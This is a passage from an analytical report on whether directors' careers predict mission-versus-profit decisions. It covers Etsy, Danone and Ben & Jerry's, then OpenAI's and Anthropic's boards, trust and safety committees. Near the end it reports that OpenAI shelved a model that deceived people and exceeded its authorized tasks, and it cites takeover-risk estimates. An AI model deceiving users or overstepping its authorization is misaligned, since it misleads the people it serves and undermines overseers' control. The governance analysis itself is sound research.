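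That afternoon, Etsy announced that Chad Dickerson, who held both jobs, was leaving. Two larger investors, TPG and Dragoneer, disclosed stakes of 4.3 and 3.7 percent the same month and also pressed for changes, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018). Etsy cut 230 jobs that year, or 22 percent of its staff.

The new chief executive, Josh Silverman, was already a director and had been an executive at eBay and American Express. The new chair, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson, had joined the board in 2007. Wilson was a director both when Etsy became a B Corp in 2012 and when it changed course in 2017, so having a venture capitalist on the board can't by itself explain the change. Silverman's career is a better clue, since he was known for turning companies around by cutting costs. But the board presumably chose him because it had already decided to cut costs, which would make this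 a selection effect.

In November 2017, Etsy gave up its B Corp certification. To keep it, Etsy would have had to legally become a benefit corporation. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* quotes Silverman's explanation that converting was complicated and untested for a public company. That was a fair description in 2017, when the Delaware form was four years old, but it also suited a board whose investors wanted lower costs.

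### Danone

The French food company Danone had gone further than Etsy. In June 2020, it became the first listed company to adopt the French status of "entreprise à mission", which meant writing a social purpose into its articles of association. More than 99 percent of votes were in favor, according to Danone's *Annual General Meeting of June 26, 2020* (2020). A new ten-member Mission Committee, including the trade unionist Sharan Burrow and the economist Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, would check the company's progress. Its job was to review and challenge Danone's plans, but shareholders still elected nearly all the directors.

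Nine months later, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the new status. The pandemic had badly hurt sales of bottled water, and two funds, Artisan Partners and Bluebell Capital, had called for Faber to go. The Conversation reports that together they owned less than 6 percent of Danone. They complained about poor results and how Faber had spent the company's money, and Bluebell added that he had not balanced shareholder value and sustainability properly. Artisan was not among the shareholders who had approved the mission status, according to a New York Times article that Econlib quotes.

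The other shareholders may have wanted both the mission and better results, and in June 2020 nobody had asked them to choose between them. It was as easy for them to support the mission as it was for the Swedish directors to support a broad website statement.

Gilles Schnepp replaced Faber as chairman. According to Danone (2021), he began his career at Merrill Lynch, ran the electrical equipment maker Legrand for many years, and had recently taken an advisory job at a private equity firm. He had been on the board only since December. *Danone board ousts boss Faber after activist pressure*, a Reuters report, says that the two funds had publicly backed Schnepp for chairman, and that Bluebell's chairman credited him with leading the board to its decision. If that is right, one new director had a lot of influence, though Bluebell had an interest in praising the candidate it had backed.

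Most of the change in the board's makeup came after the decision. In July 2021, Danone said that every director except Schnepp and the two employee representatives would leave by 2023. According to Danone (2022), chief executives and former chief executives would hold 60 percent of the seats by the end of April 2022, about a year too late for that percentage to have served as a warning.

Danone has kept its mission status, while Etsy lost its certificate within months. One reason may be that Etsy had to act to keep its certificate, whereas Danone's status would continue unless the company asked shareholders to change the articles again. Keeping the status doesn't prove that Danone still pursues the mission as hard as it did under Faber.

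### Ben & Jerry's

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a protection that the directors of Etsy and Danone lacked. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, the merger agreement created a board with primary responsibility for the company's social mission. The independent directors chose their own successors, and the owner could remove one only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that gives the former directors' side of the dispute, describes these terms and quotes a Unilever lawyer's assurance that the company could not simply "run out the clock."

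Ben & Jerry's *How We're Structured* described six independent directors in early 2025. The chair, Anuradha Mittal, had founded a policy institute that works on human rights and land. The others were a community organizer, a human rights educator, a historian of the Islamic world, the head of an impact investment fund and the chief executive of a media company.

The conflict began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded by selling the brand's rights there to an Israeli businessman. In 2022, the board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees voting against, as Fortune (2022) reported. The directors split exactly by who had appointed them, but most of the other directors also had different careers from Unilever's two appointees. This is the faultline problem again, and we can't tell from the vote alone whether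 appointment or professional background explains the split.

The two sides settled that December, then disagreed over what Ben & Jerry's could say publicly. According to the brief, Unilever blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and a post criticizing Donald Trump's policies. The directors sued again in November 2024. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company on December 6, 2025. Within ten days, Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that counted past service. The limit forced out Mittal as well as the organizer and the investor, so the investor's background in finance offered no protection. Magnum told three other directors to complete training and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge", according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). By late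 January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had ties to the owner.

Magnum says that the directors had become ineligible and that its rules follow standard governance codes. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct. Mittal has sued for defamation. If the accusation is true, Mittal's removal may have had little to do with the mission, but the accusation would not explain why five other directors also lost their seats.

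On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel) explains that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules. The agreement gave them authority over the mission, which the judge acknowledged was "in tension" with the limits on their power to sue, according to *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026).

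Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors: a civil rights lawyer, the head of a racial and economic equity institute, and the head of an environmental charity. The table compares the two boards.

| | Before December 2025 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent directors from activism, nonprofits or academia | 4 | 3 |
| Independent directors from business or investment | 2 | 0 |
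| Directors with ties to the owner | 2 | 2 |
| First group's share of the board | 50% | 60% |

The new board looks slightly more mission-minded than the old one by the usual measure of board composition. But the company found the new directors through an executive search, while the old directors had been free to choose their own successors. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the appointments were improper and part of an attempt to weaken the social mission. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

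The new board will be an unusually good test of whether directors' backgrounds matter. If it soon approves statements that Magnum dislikes, their backgrounds probably still matter. If it stays quiet on subjects the old board fought over, the change in who chose the directors is a likelier explanation than their careers, though the new directors may also have learned from what happened to the old ones.

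### Starting fights and winning them

Directors' backgrounds can still matter after the owners stop tolerating the board. The Ben & Jerry's board opposed its owner for more than four years, and sued it twice, before losing its seats. But the owner won most of the disputes during that time. It sold the rights to the brand in Israel and, by the directors' account, blocked their statements. The owner's power explains these outcomes better than the directors' careers do, though their careers may help explain why the board chose to oppose the owner.

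The claim is also hard to test because someone can say the owners tolerated the decision whenever a board gets its way. To test it fairly, researchers would need to record the owners' preferences before the board votes.

Etsy and Danone are weaker evidence for the claim than they seem, because shareholders did not vote the directors out in either case. The investors who campaigned for change held about 10 percent of Etsy and less than 6 percent of Danone, so they would have needed many allies to win a vote. The directors may have feared losing such a vote, but they may instead have agreed with the critics after seeing the same disappointing results, in which case appointing power would not explain what they did.

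Defenders of mission-protecting contracts can reply that these protections only had to make removing a board slow and expensive, not impossible, and that they did so at Ben & Jerry's for 25 years. According to the former directors' brief, the board kept a Vermont factory open and resisted cheaper ingredients, and the foundation received more than $68 million from Unilever. The 2022 settlement provided for a further $25 million for charities and Palestinian farmers, although the two sides still disagree about whether Unilever kept to it.

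Publicity can also deter an owner from overriding a mission-minded board. Cohen now runs a campaign called "Free Ben & Jerry's" (Fortune, 2026), and many customers buy the brand partly for its politics. That may be why the company filled the empty seats with people from civil rights and environmental groups when it could have chosen food executives. If so, the owner had the power to appoint directors, but public pressure limited how it used that power.

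Making a board harder to override deters an owner only if the trouble outweighs what the owner has at stake. Magnum went ahead despite a lawsuit and an angry founder. But if an organization will make its most important decisions within a few years, delaying the owner by even two or three years might be enough.

### The conflicts nobody reports

All three companies are famous consumer brands, and all three conflicts ended with someone losing a job. Klettner and colleagues report that there were 9,552 certified B Corps in 2025. The press never reports most disagreements between their owners and directors.

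Press coverage could give a badly distorted picture of how disputes between owners and boards end. Suppose 1,000 benefit corporations have a serious dispute. In 700 of them, the owners back down or compromise in private, and in 300 they replace the directors or the chief executive. If journalists cover 1 percent of the private endings and 10 percent of the dismissals, they will report 7 private endings and 30 dismissals. Readers would conclude that owners win about 80 percent of disputes, when they actually win 30 percent.

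A researcher could use the B Corp records to test whether directors' careers still predict which companies leave among those with similar owners. The researcher could draw 200 companies at random from the 1,849 that left and 200 from those that stayed, then find out who sat on each board a few years earlier and who had the power to replace those directors. Tracing the directors would take a lot of work because many of these companies are small and private.

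## OpenAI and Anthropic: board appointments and the decisions that followed

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want advanced AI to benefit humanity, and both earn money by selling access to AI models. The two aims conflict most clearly when a new model is nearly ready. Releasing it brings in revenue and stops customers from going to a rival, but the model might help criminals break into computers, or act in ways its developers didn't intend.

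The owner of Ben & Jerry's eventually replaced the directors who opposed it. Outside investors would find that much harder at either lab, because the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent choose their own successors and a trust with no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's board. If directors' careers influence board decisions mainly when owners can't remove the directors, they should influence decisions at both labs.

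### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with two directors, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the later changes from tax filings and archived web pages. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. Karnofsky left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that September.

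At the start of 2023, OpenAI's board had nine members. Three left by July: the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis, and Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer who wanted to run for president. Nobody replaced them. A reader who commented on the timeline cites press reports that the remaining directors couldn't agree on candidates.

On November 17, 2023, four of the six remaining directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. The four were Toner, the technology executive Tasha McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

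Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and Loeber thinks this made their votes predictable. But Altman's dismissal needed all four votes, and the other two came from D'Angelo, a software executive, and one of OpenAI's own managers. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chat platform that partly competed with OpenAI, so his occupation alone would not have revealed all his interests.

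The three earlier departures may have mattered as much as anyone's career. Loeber thinks the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. One more opponent would still have lost the vote 4–3, though that director might have persuaded a colleague or warned Altman. Two more would have produced a 4–4 tie, and all three would have defeated the motion 5–4. The departures also raised the share of directors with ties to AI policy from two in nine to two in six, a change that an outsider tracking only new appointments in 2023 would have missed.

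Altman returned as chief executive four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Sutskever signed their letter. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The employees and investors had no legal right to choose directors, but they won because OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff. People without the right to appoint directors can therefore still override a board, and the directors' careers can't explain why this board reversed itself within a week.

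It is also unclear whether Altman's dismissal arose from a conflict between mission and profit. The board said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a later review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI's new board had commissioned the review and had a stake in its findings. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, according to Fortune's (2026) coverage of the trial in Musk's lawsuit. If the directors couldn't rely on what Altman told them, they couldn't oversee safety properly, so the dispute about candor may have been partly about the mission.

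### Executives take over

The new board's three members were D'Angelo, former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, and the economist and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023), a board adviser said the board needed people who understood AI and the debate about its direction. The table shows the main appointments since then. The board made all these appointments itself, although the first ones came out of the negotiations over Altman's return.

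| Date | New directors | Main career |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor | Technology executive |
| | Larry Summers | Economist and government official |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Doctor, drug company executive and foundation head |
| | Nicole Seligman | Corporate lawyer and media executive |
| | Fidji Simo | Technology executive |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | Army general and cybersecurity official |
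| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | Machine learning professor |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | Bank chief executives |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher |

Six of these eleven people made their careers mainly in business or finance, seven if Desmond-Hellmann counts as an executive. None of the first five was an AI researcher. By the usual measure of board composition, OpenAI's board moved sharply toward business after the crisis and has since moved partway back.

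OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after the company broke up a team that worked on AI safety (Morris, 2024). The first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, and their job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, therefore helped to review his own company's safety practices. That September, Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and it gained the power to delay releases.

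Nakasone and Kolter joined the board during this period of criticism. OpenAI presented Nakasone's appointment as evidence of its commitment to safety and security. But it may have appointed him to reassure critics, so the appointment doesn't prove that the company has become more careful.

### One nonprofit, two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls and owns a large stake in OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan for about a year and won several commitments. The Foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, which is stricter than Delaware's usual duty to balance it against other interests.

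The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the Foundation's board and also has authority over the company. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, Kolter is a voting member of the Foundation's board but only an observer on the company's board.

In July 2026, Vélez, who founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs BNY, a large American custody bank, joined both OpenAI boards. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interprets the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027. If the bankers were selected for that reason, their appointments may be better evidence of a coming listing than of how they will vote on safety.

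Christiano, who joined on September 9, has nearly the opposite background. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback. He also founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, and then tested models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, but like Kolter, he is only an observer on the company's board.

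The company's board looks more commercial than the Foundation's because Vélez and Vince vote on both, while the two AI safety researchers vote only on the Foundation's. A study that coded only the company's board would miss the two safety researchers. This could be a serious mistake when predicting releases, since Сизов (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, writes that the committee has the final say on them.

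In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable, and he asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behavior they can verify. By mid-November, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent and said labs should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now," according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

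These statements are better evidence of how Christiano would vote than general praise for the mission would be, because he named something his own organization might have to give up. But he has one vote, and a committee that can block a release may not be able to stop research. If OpenAI continues the work he objects to, we won't know whether his colleagues disagreed with him or the committee lacked the authority to stop it.

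### Anthropic's changing trustees

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust alongside its board instead of a nonprofit parent. The trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms and may not have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their successors, though Anthropic says they consult the company.

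| Trustee | Main career | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health charities | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | National security research | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
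| Richard Fontaine | National security think tank | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Judge and legal scholar | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and central banker | June or July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist | October 2026 | |

(Fortune's own reporters disagree about the month in which Bernanke joined.)

The first group had closer ties to AI safety than the current one, but only Christiano had made a career of it. Matheny had worked on AI policy, and Robinson led an organization in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who worry about AI. Bahl and Shah ran charities that mostly work on health and poverty.

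None of the four current trustees comes mainly from AI safety. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah fit the last three fairly well. Stubbs advises the government on defense and technology and has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI. That work is useful, but it isn't the same as studying how AI might escape human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

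By the same standard, OpenAI now has more safety expertise among its overseers than Anthropic, with Kolter and Christiano on its committee. Anthropic's founders have worked on AI safety for years, but they also run the company, and the trust is supposed to be independent of them.

As an Anthropic trustee, Christiano could help elect directors but had no vote on whether to release a model. At OpenAI, he now sits on a committee that can reportedly stop a release. His professional background was much the same in both roles, so predicting his influence would also require knowing which role he held.

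Both labs have also hired people who were supposed to oversee them. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Simo went from OpenAI's board to running its applications business in 2025. Overseers who hope for a job may hesitate to annoy the people who could offer one, and their earlier careers would not reveal that hesitation. Neither move shows that Cuéllar or Simo had been lenient with management.

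### Whom the trust elected

The trust has used its votes to elect business executives. The table lists Anthropic's directors at the time of the October 2026 prospectus. The last column shows who elected each director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which worked out by elimination who elected Liddell.

| Director | Main career | Elected by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | AI researcher, chief executive of Anthropic | Common shareholders |
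| Daniela Amodei | Executive, president of Anthropic and chair of the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capitalist | Preferred shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Trust |
| Vacant | Until May 2026, the software executive Jay Kreps | Trust |

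These careers alone suggest a commercially minded board, but people from charities and think tanks chose most of these executives and can remove them, which suggests a mission-minded one. The trustees may simply have wanted directors who could supervise a very large company. They may also have looked for executives who shared their concerns, which can't be seen from a list of past jobs.

Even the directors' careers are hard to classify. Liddell has been both a finance chief and a Trump White House official. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch, identifies him by the first job, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters article, identifies him by the second.

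Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither has worked as an AI researcher, but two members of OpenAI's equivalent committee have. The resource view of directors still offers a reason to choose them. Drug companies have to test their products and satisfy regulators before selling them, so Narasimhan knows what it is like to wait for safety results while a rival moves ahead, and what the delay costs. Because the committee has only two members, neither can outvote the other.

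Kreps's departure left the trust without a working majority for about five months, including most of the preparation for the listing. The trust has the right to elect four of seven directors, but with one seat empty, its choices held only three of the six filled seats. Under the rules loops describes, which date from before the listing, Dario Amodei could break a tie. The trust had been able to fill the empty seat since May but had not done so by late October.

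### The founders' vote

Just before Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, it created a single share for a company that its seven co-founders own. This share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders agree, they cast their whole 50.1 percent of the votes as a block, so four people can settle the result. If they can't agree, those votes are split in proportion to the public's. This voting power ends once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL, directors outside the founders' control will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt by new owners to replace them.

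The share gives the founders votes but has no financial value. They still have a financial interest in the company because each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83 that the Associated Press reported. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave them about $4 billion each. At OpenAI, the Foundation holds its stake as a charity, but it also has more to spend if the company does well.

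Neither arrangement removes commercial pressure. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, and has to earn or raise that money whoever its directors are. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will ask investors for patience in its first years on the market. Impatient shareholders can't change the board, but they can sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to keep employees who own stock.

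### Is the trust too weak or too strong?

The most persistent doubt about the trust is whether others can override it. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experiment and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, but it did not give the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that publishing the figures would do Anthropic little harm unless they made the trust look weak.

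Defenders reply that Anthropic's charter gives the trust the right to elect a majority of the board, and that nobody can convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one without the trust's agreement. loops confirms that reading of the charter, but points out that any way of dissolving the trust must then be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The defense therefore answers the charge that management controls the board, but not the one about the failsafe. If the founders' new share counts in a failsafe vote, no majority can form without it, so the founders could protect the trust from everyone else but would also be best placed to weaken it.

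The prospectus revealed another limit on the trust's power. According to 凤凰网, when the trust picks a "designated" director for one of its seats, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent but exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

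Employees' influence could help the mission or hurt it. Many Anthropic employees joined because of its mission, and they could block a careless trustee's choice. But most also own stock, and OpenAI's employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, helped overturn their board's decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can stop company decisions, but the documented route is indirect. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees can then press the directors they elected to vote the action down, or replace them with directors who will. That might work for a merger that takes months, but it would be slow for a model release planned within days. Anthropic said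 in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

Other critics worry that the trust has too much power. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, warn of what they call "Ben & Jerry's risk". According to Fortune, they think people appointed to guard a mission may harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. The 2023 crisis at OpenAI gives this view some support, since the directors who dismissed Altman ended up handing the board to business executives. Fried thinks OpenAI's 2025 restructuring didn't solve this problem.

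Both criticisms could be right, because the trust might be able to cause a crisis without being able to change a release. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or blocking a decision, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it has been unable to act or has had no reason to.

### Who made the decisions

A director's career can only explain a decision that the director took part in. The table shows what is public about that.

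| Decision | Who decided |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, November 2023 | Four of the board's six directors |
| OpenAI reinstates Altman, November 2023 | The board, under pressure from staff and investors |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The company announced it; any role of the board or trust is not public |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The head of safety explained it; any role of the board or committee is not public |

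Under both labs' written policies, managers usually decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision and inform the board and the trust. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, managers decide with advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse them. Directors' careers would then matter mostly through what managers expect the board to accept, and those expectations leave no record.

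### Two models held back

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organizations access to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

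Dario Amodei was the only AI researcher on Anthropic's board at the time, and the other directors came from business or investment. If directors' careers predicted releases, we would have expected a normal launch, but Anthropic restricted the release. The prediction may have failed because the board never voted on the release, or because managers who care about safety chose caution. The restriction may also have made commercial sense, since an attack using the model would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and invited regulation, while the early users were the kind of large organizations that Anthropic wants as customers.

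The delay was also short. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). A researcher comparing boards should leave out that withdrawal because the government made the decision.

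In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

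News of the withdrawal came on September 28, less than three weeks after Christiano joined the committee that oversees releases. His career would have predicted the decision, but the careers of the two bankers who had joined only two months earlier would have predicted a release on schedule. Picking the appointment that fits the result doesn't show that backgrounds predict decisions. Christiano also had little time to influence this one, and the company already had its standards and tests. If managers withdrew the model themselves, the committee may never have had to vote on it.

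The bankers might have agreed with the decision anyway. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a danger, and banks are among the customers least able to tolerate it. Vélez and Vince have run heavily regulated companies where a serious failure of control could get them fired. That background could make them more cautious than a software executive about an unreliable model, even if it made them more eager to raise prices or list the company's shares.

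OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model, and the public waited about two months for a model of Mythos's class. Neither lab has said how much revenue it gave up. Both gave safety as the reason, and outsiders should treat both explanations with the same caution, since each lab benefits from looking responsible. A better test would be a decision to hold back a safe, reliable and profitable model purely because it would speed up a dangerous race, which neither lab did here.

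Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic's investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. The same question applies to OpenAI. There is no public sign that either lab had to choose between pausing a release and meeting its revenue targets in the two cases above.

### When the rules themselves change

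A safety policy commits a lab in advance, so changing the policy can be better evidence of the lab's priorities than delaying a single model. At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it could show beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. Time reported that Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if its rivals continued. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as taking a similar position, in which Anthropic supports an industry-wide slowdown but won't slow down alone. OpenAI had made its own policy more flexible in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

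Boards full of executives and investors would be likely to approve changes like these, so directors' careers correctly predicted the outcome at both labs. Competition also predicted it, because each lab feared losing ground to the other. A board of AI safety researchers might also have decided that a unilateral pause would hand the lead to someone less careful, a common argument among safety researchers. Like the microfinance experts who wanted commercial capital, directors could support the commercial option because they thought it served the mission.

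Both labs then became stricter about outside assessment. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own staff. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Anthropic can ask METR to redact parts of its reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Neither lab has disclosed whether its board voted on these arrangements.

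OpenAI and Anthropic adopted similar measures about a month apart, although their overseers had different backgrounds. OpenAI's had recently come to include two bankers and a leading alignment researcher, while Anthropic's trust had just added an economist and a physicist. Employees at several AI companies had asked for stronger outside checks that summer, and legislators were considering making them compulsory. Those pressures, and the fear of looking less responsible than a rival, probably explain the timing better than the directors' professional backgrounds do.

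## Could board composition give early warning of a lab's choices?

Labs usually announce new directors by name, so outsiders can look up their careers the same day, but the reasons for a lab's decisions often never become public. Board composition could therefore be a useful leading indicator, meaning a measure that changes before an outcome and improves forecasts of it. To test this, researchers would have to turn directors' careers into numbers, define what counts as a change of course, and find enough cases to tell a pattern from chance.

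### Turning careers into numbers

Hillman, Cannella and Paetzold sorted directors into four groups instead of just insiders and outsiders. Insiders work for the company or used to. Business experts have run other companies. Support specialists include lawyers and bankers, and community influentials include politicians, academics and leaders of social organizations.

These groups suit an ordinary company better than an AI lab. Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, would probably be in the same group as a retired senator. A researcher interested in safety would need to add a group for it and decide which directors belong in that group before looking at what the labs did.

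Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren (2018), in *Director skill sets*, used companies' own descriptions instead. Since 2010, listed American companies have had to explain why they chose each director. The rule also covers registration statements, so it should apply to Anthropic's prospectus, but not yet to OpenAI, which is still private. They built a dictionary of common phrases and used it to sort the explanations from 1,031 companies into 20 skills. The average director had about three. For example, a university president on the board of the department store chain J.C. Penney would be hard to classify from a list of jobs, but the company said that he understood younger customers and knew about management, pay and governance.

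Companies' descriptions of directors are not very stable, though. When a director stayed on a board from one year to the next, the listed skills changed about 20 percent of the time. Adams and colleagues also measured how far companies agreed about directors who sat on more than one board. The average score was 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement. For a director on two boards, the lowest possible score is 0.5, and 0.62 means that only about a quarter of the skills named by either company were named by both. Every board in the sample also had someone with finance or accounting skills, so recording whether a board has a finance expert would not distinguish between boards.

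On a small board, the result can depend on how a director who fits two categories is counted. Vas Narasimhan, a director of Anthropic, trained as a physician and runs the drug company Novartis. The table shows the share of Anthropic's six filled seats in October 2026 that belonged to people from business and finance, under three reasonable rules for classifying directors.

| Coding rule | Business and finance share |
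| --- | --- |
| Anyone who has run or financed a company counts | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| The same, but Dario Amodei counts as an AI researcher | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| The same, but Narasimhan also counts as a doctor | 4 of 6 (67%) |

On a full seven-member board, each seat is worth 14 percentage points, so how a coder classifies one director can change a group's share as much as a real appointment. Counting Narasimhan in both groups avoids the choice, but then the data don't show whether he is likely to think more like a doctor or an executive when the two would disagree. The best a researcher can do is probably to have two people code every director separately and publish the results under each coding rule.

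### What counts as a change of course

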